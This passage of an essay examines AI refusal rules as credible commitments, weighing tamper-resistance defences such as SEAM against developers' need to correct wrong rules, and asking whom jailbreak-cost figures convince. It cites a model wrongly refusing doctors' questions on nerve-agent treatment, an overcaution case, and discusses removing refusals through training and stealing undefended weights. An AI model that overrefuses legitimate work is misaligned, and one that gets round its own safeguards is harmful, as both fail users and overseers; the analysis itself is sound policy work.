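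Developers will get some refusal rules wrong and need to change them through further training, which is also how attackers remove refusals. Defences such as SEAM are designed to interfere with training on harmful requests, so they may still let a developer teach the model French or make it stricter. The conflict arises when the developer wants the model to answer something it now refuses. Suppose a model wrongly refuses doctors' questions about treating nerve-agent poisoning. Training it to answer them could look much like an attack, and a defence that makes the attack cost $10 million could make the correction similarly expensive.

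A developer can avoid most of that expense by keeping a copy of the model from before the defence was added, correcting that copy, and adding the defence again. But a thief would then most want to steal the undefended copy, so the protection again depends on the developer's security. People who have only the defended version can't correct the model this way. If the developer has gone out of business or won't fix the rule, they have to pay as much as an attacker would.

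This drawback is small at present, because a few dollars' worth of training can remove current defences. It would grow with every improvement in tamper resistance, and it would extend to any other fault that training had made hard to remove along with the rule. Making a commitment impossible to remove is therefore desirable only if its developer got it right the first time.

Keeping the power to correct a model's rule also makes the rule less secure. Schelling points out that the seller in his example could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. Similarly, someone who can't break the model's rule might pressure the developer to change it, and the rule would then hold only if the developer resisted.

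### Credible to whom

Whether attack cost is the right measure therefore also depends on who has to believe in the commitment.

| Audience | What they need to believe | What attack cost adds | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Strangers can't easily misuse the model, and it will behave as expected | Evidence about strangers | Failure rates in ordinary use, and notice of changes to the rule |
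| A regulator | The rule holds across the market | A figure to compare and set a minimum for | Independent, dated tests that include the weakest models |
| A rival developer or government | The developer hasn't removed the rule for its own use | Almost nothing | Inspection, and penalties for breaking the promise |

A hospital that buys access to a model needs to know that the model won't refuse a legitimate question in an emergency, and that the developer won't change the rules without telling anyone. If its own staff never attempt a jailbreak, it has little interest in whether one costs $300 or $14,000.

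Attack cost is most useful to a regulator, who can use it to compare products and set a minimum. But a developer that chooses its own testers, domain and access level can make the figure look better. Schechter considered a similar problem, in which a company wants to advertise a flaw in a competitor's product without revealing it. He proposed that a third party, trusted by both the company and its customers, confirm that the flaw was real and that the company had paid the stated price. A regulator could also hold the developer liable for false claims. Schelling lists the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations, because it lets them make promises that others can rely on.

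A rival is in the position of the seller in Schelling's example. It wants to know whether the developer itself will keep to the rule, perhaps a promise that nobody will use the model to design weapons. The developer already has the weights, and probably a version from before the refusal training, so it can get around the rule for almost nothing. Even if a jailbreak price of $14 million showed that outsiders can't use the model this way, the rival still wouldn't know whether the company's own staff would.

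To convince a rival, the developer has to bind itself through inspections it can't refuse or penalties it can't negotiate away. Schelling suggests that the house buyer could bet with many people instead of one, since the seller might find it too expensive to buy them all out. A developer that made the same promise to its customers, its insurers and several governments would find it similarly hard to get them all to release it quietly from that promise.
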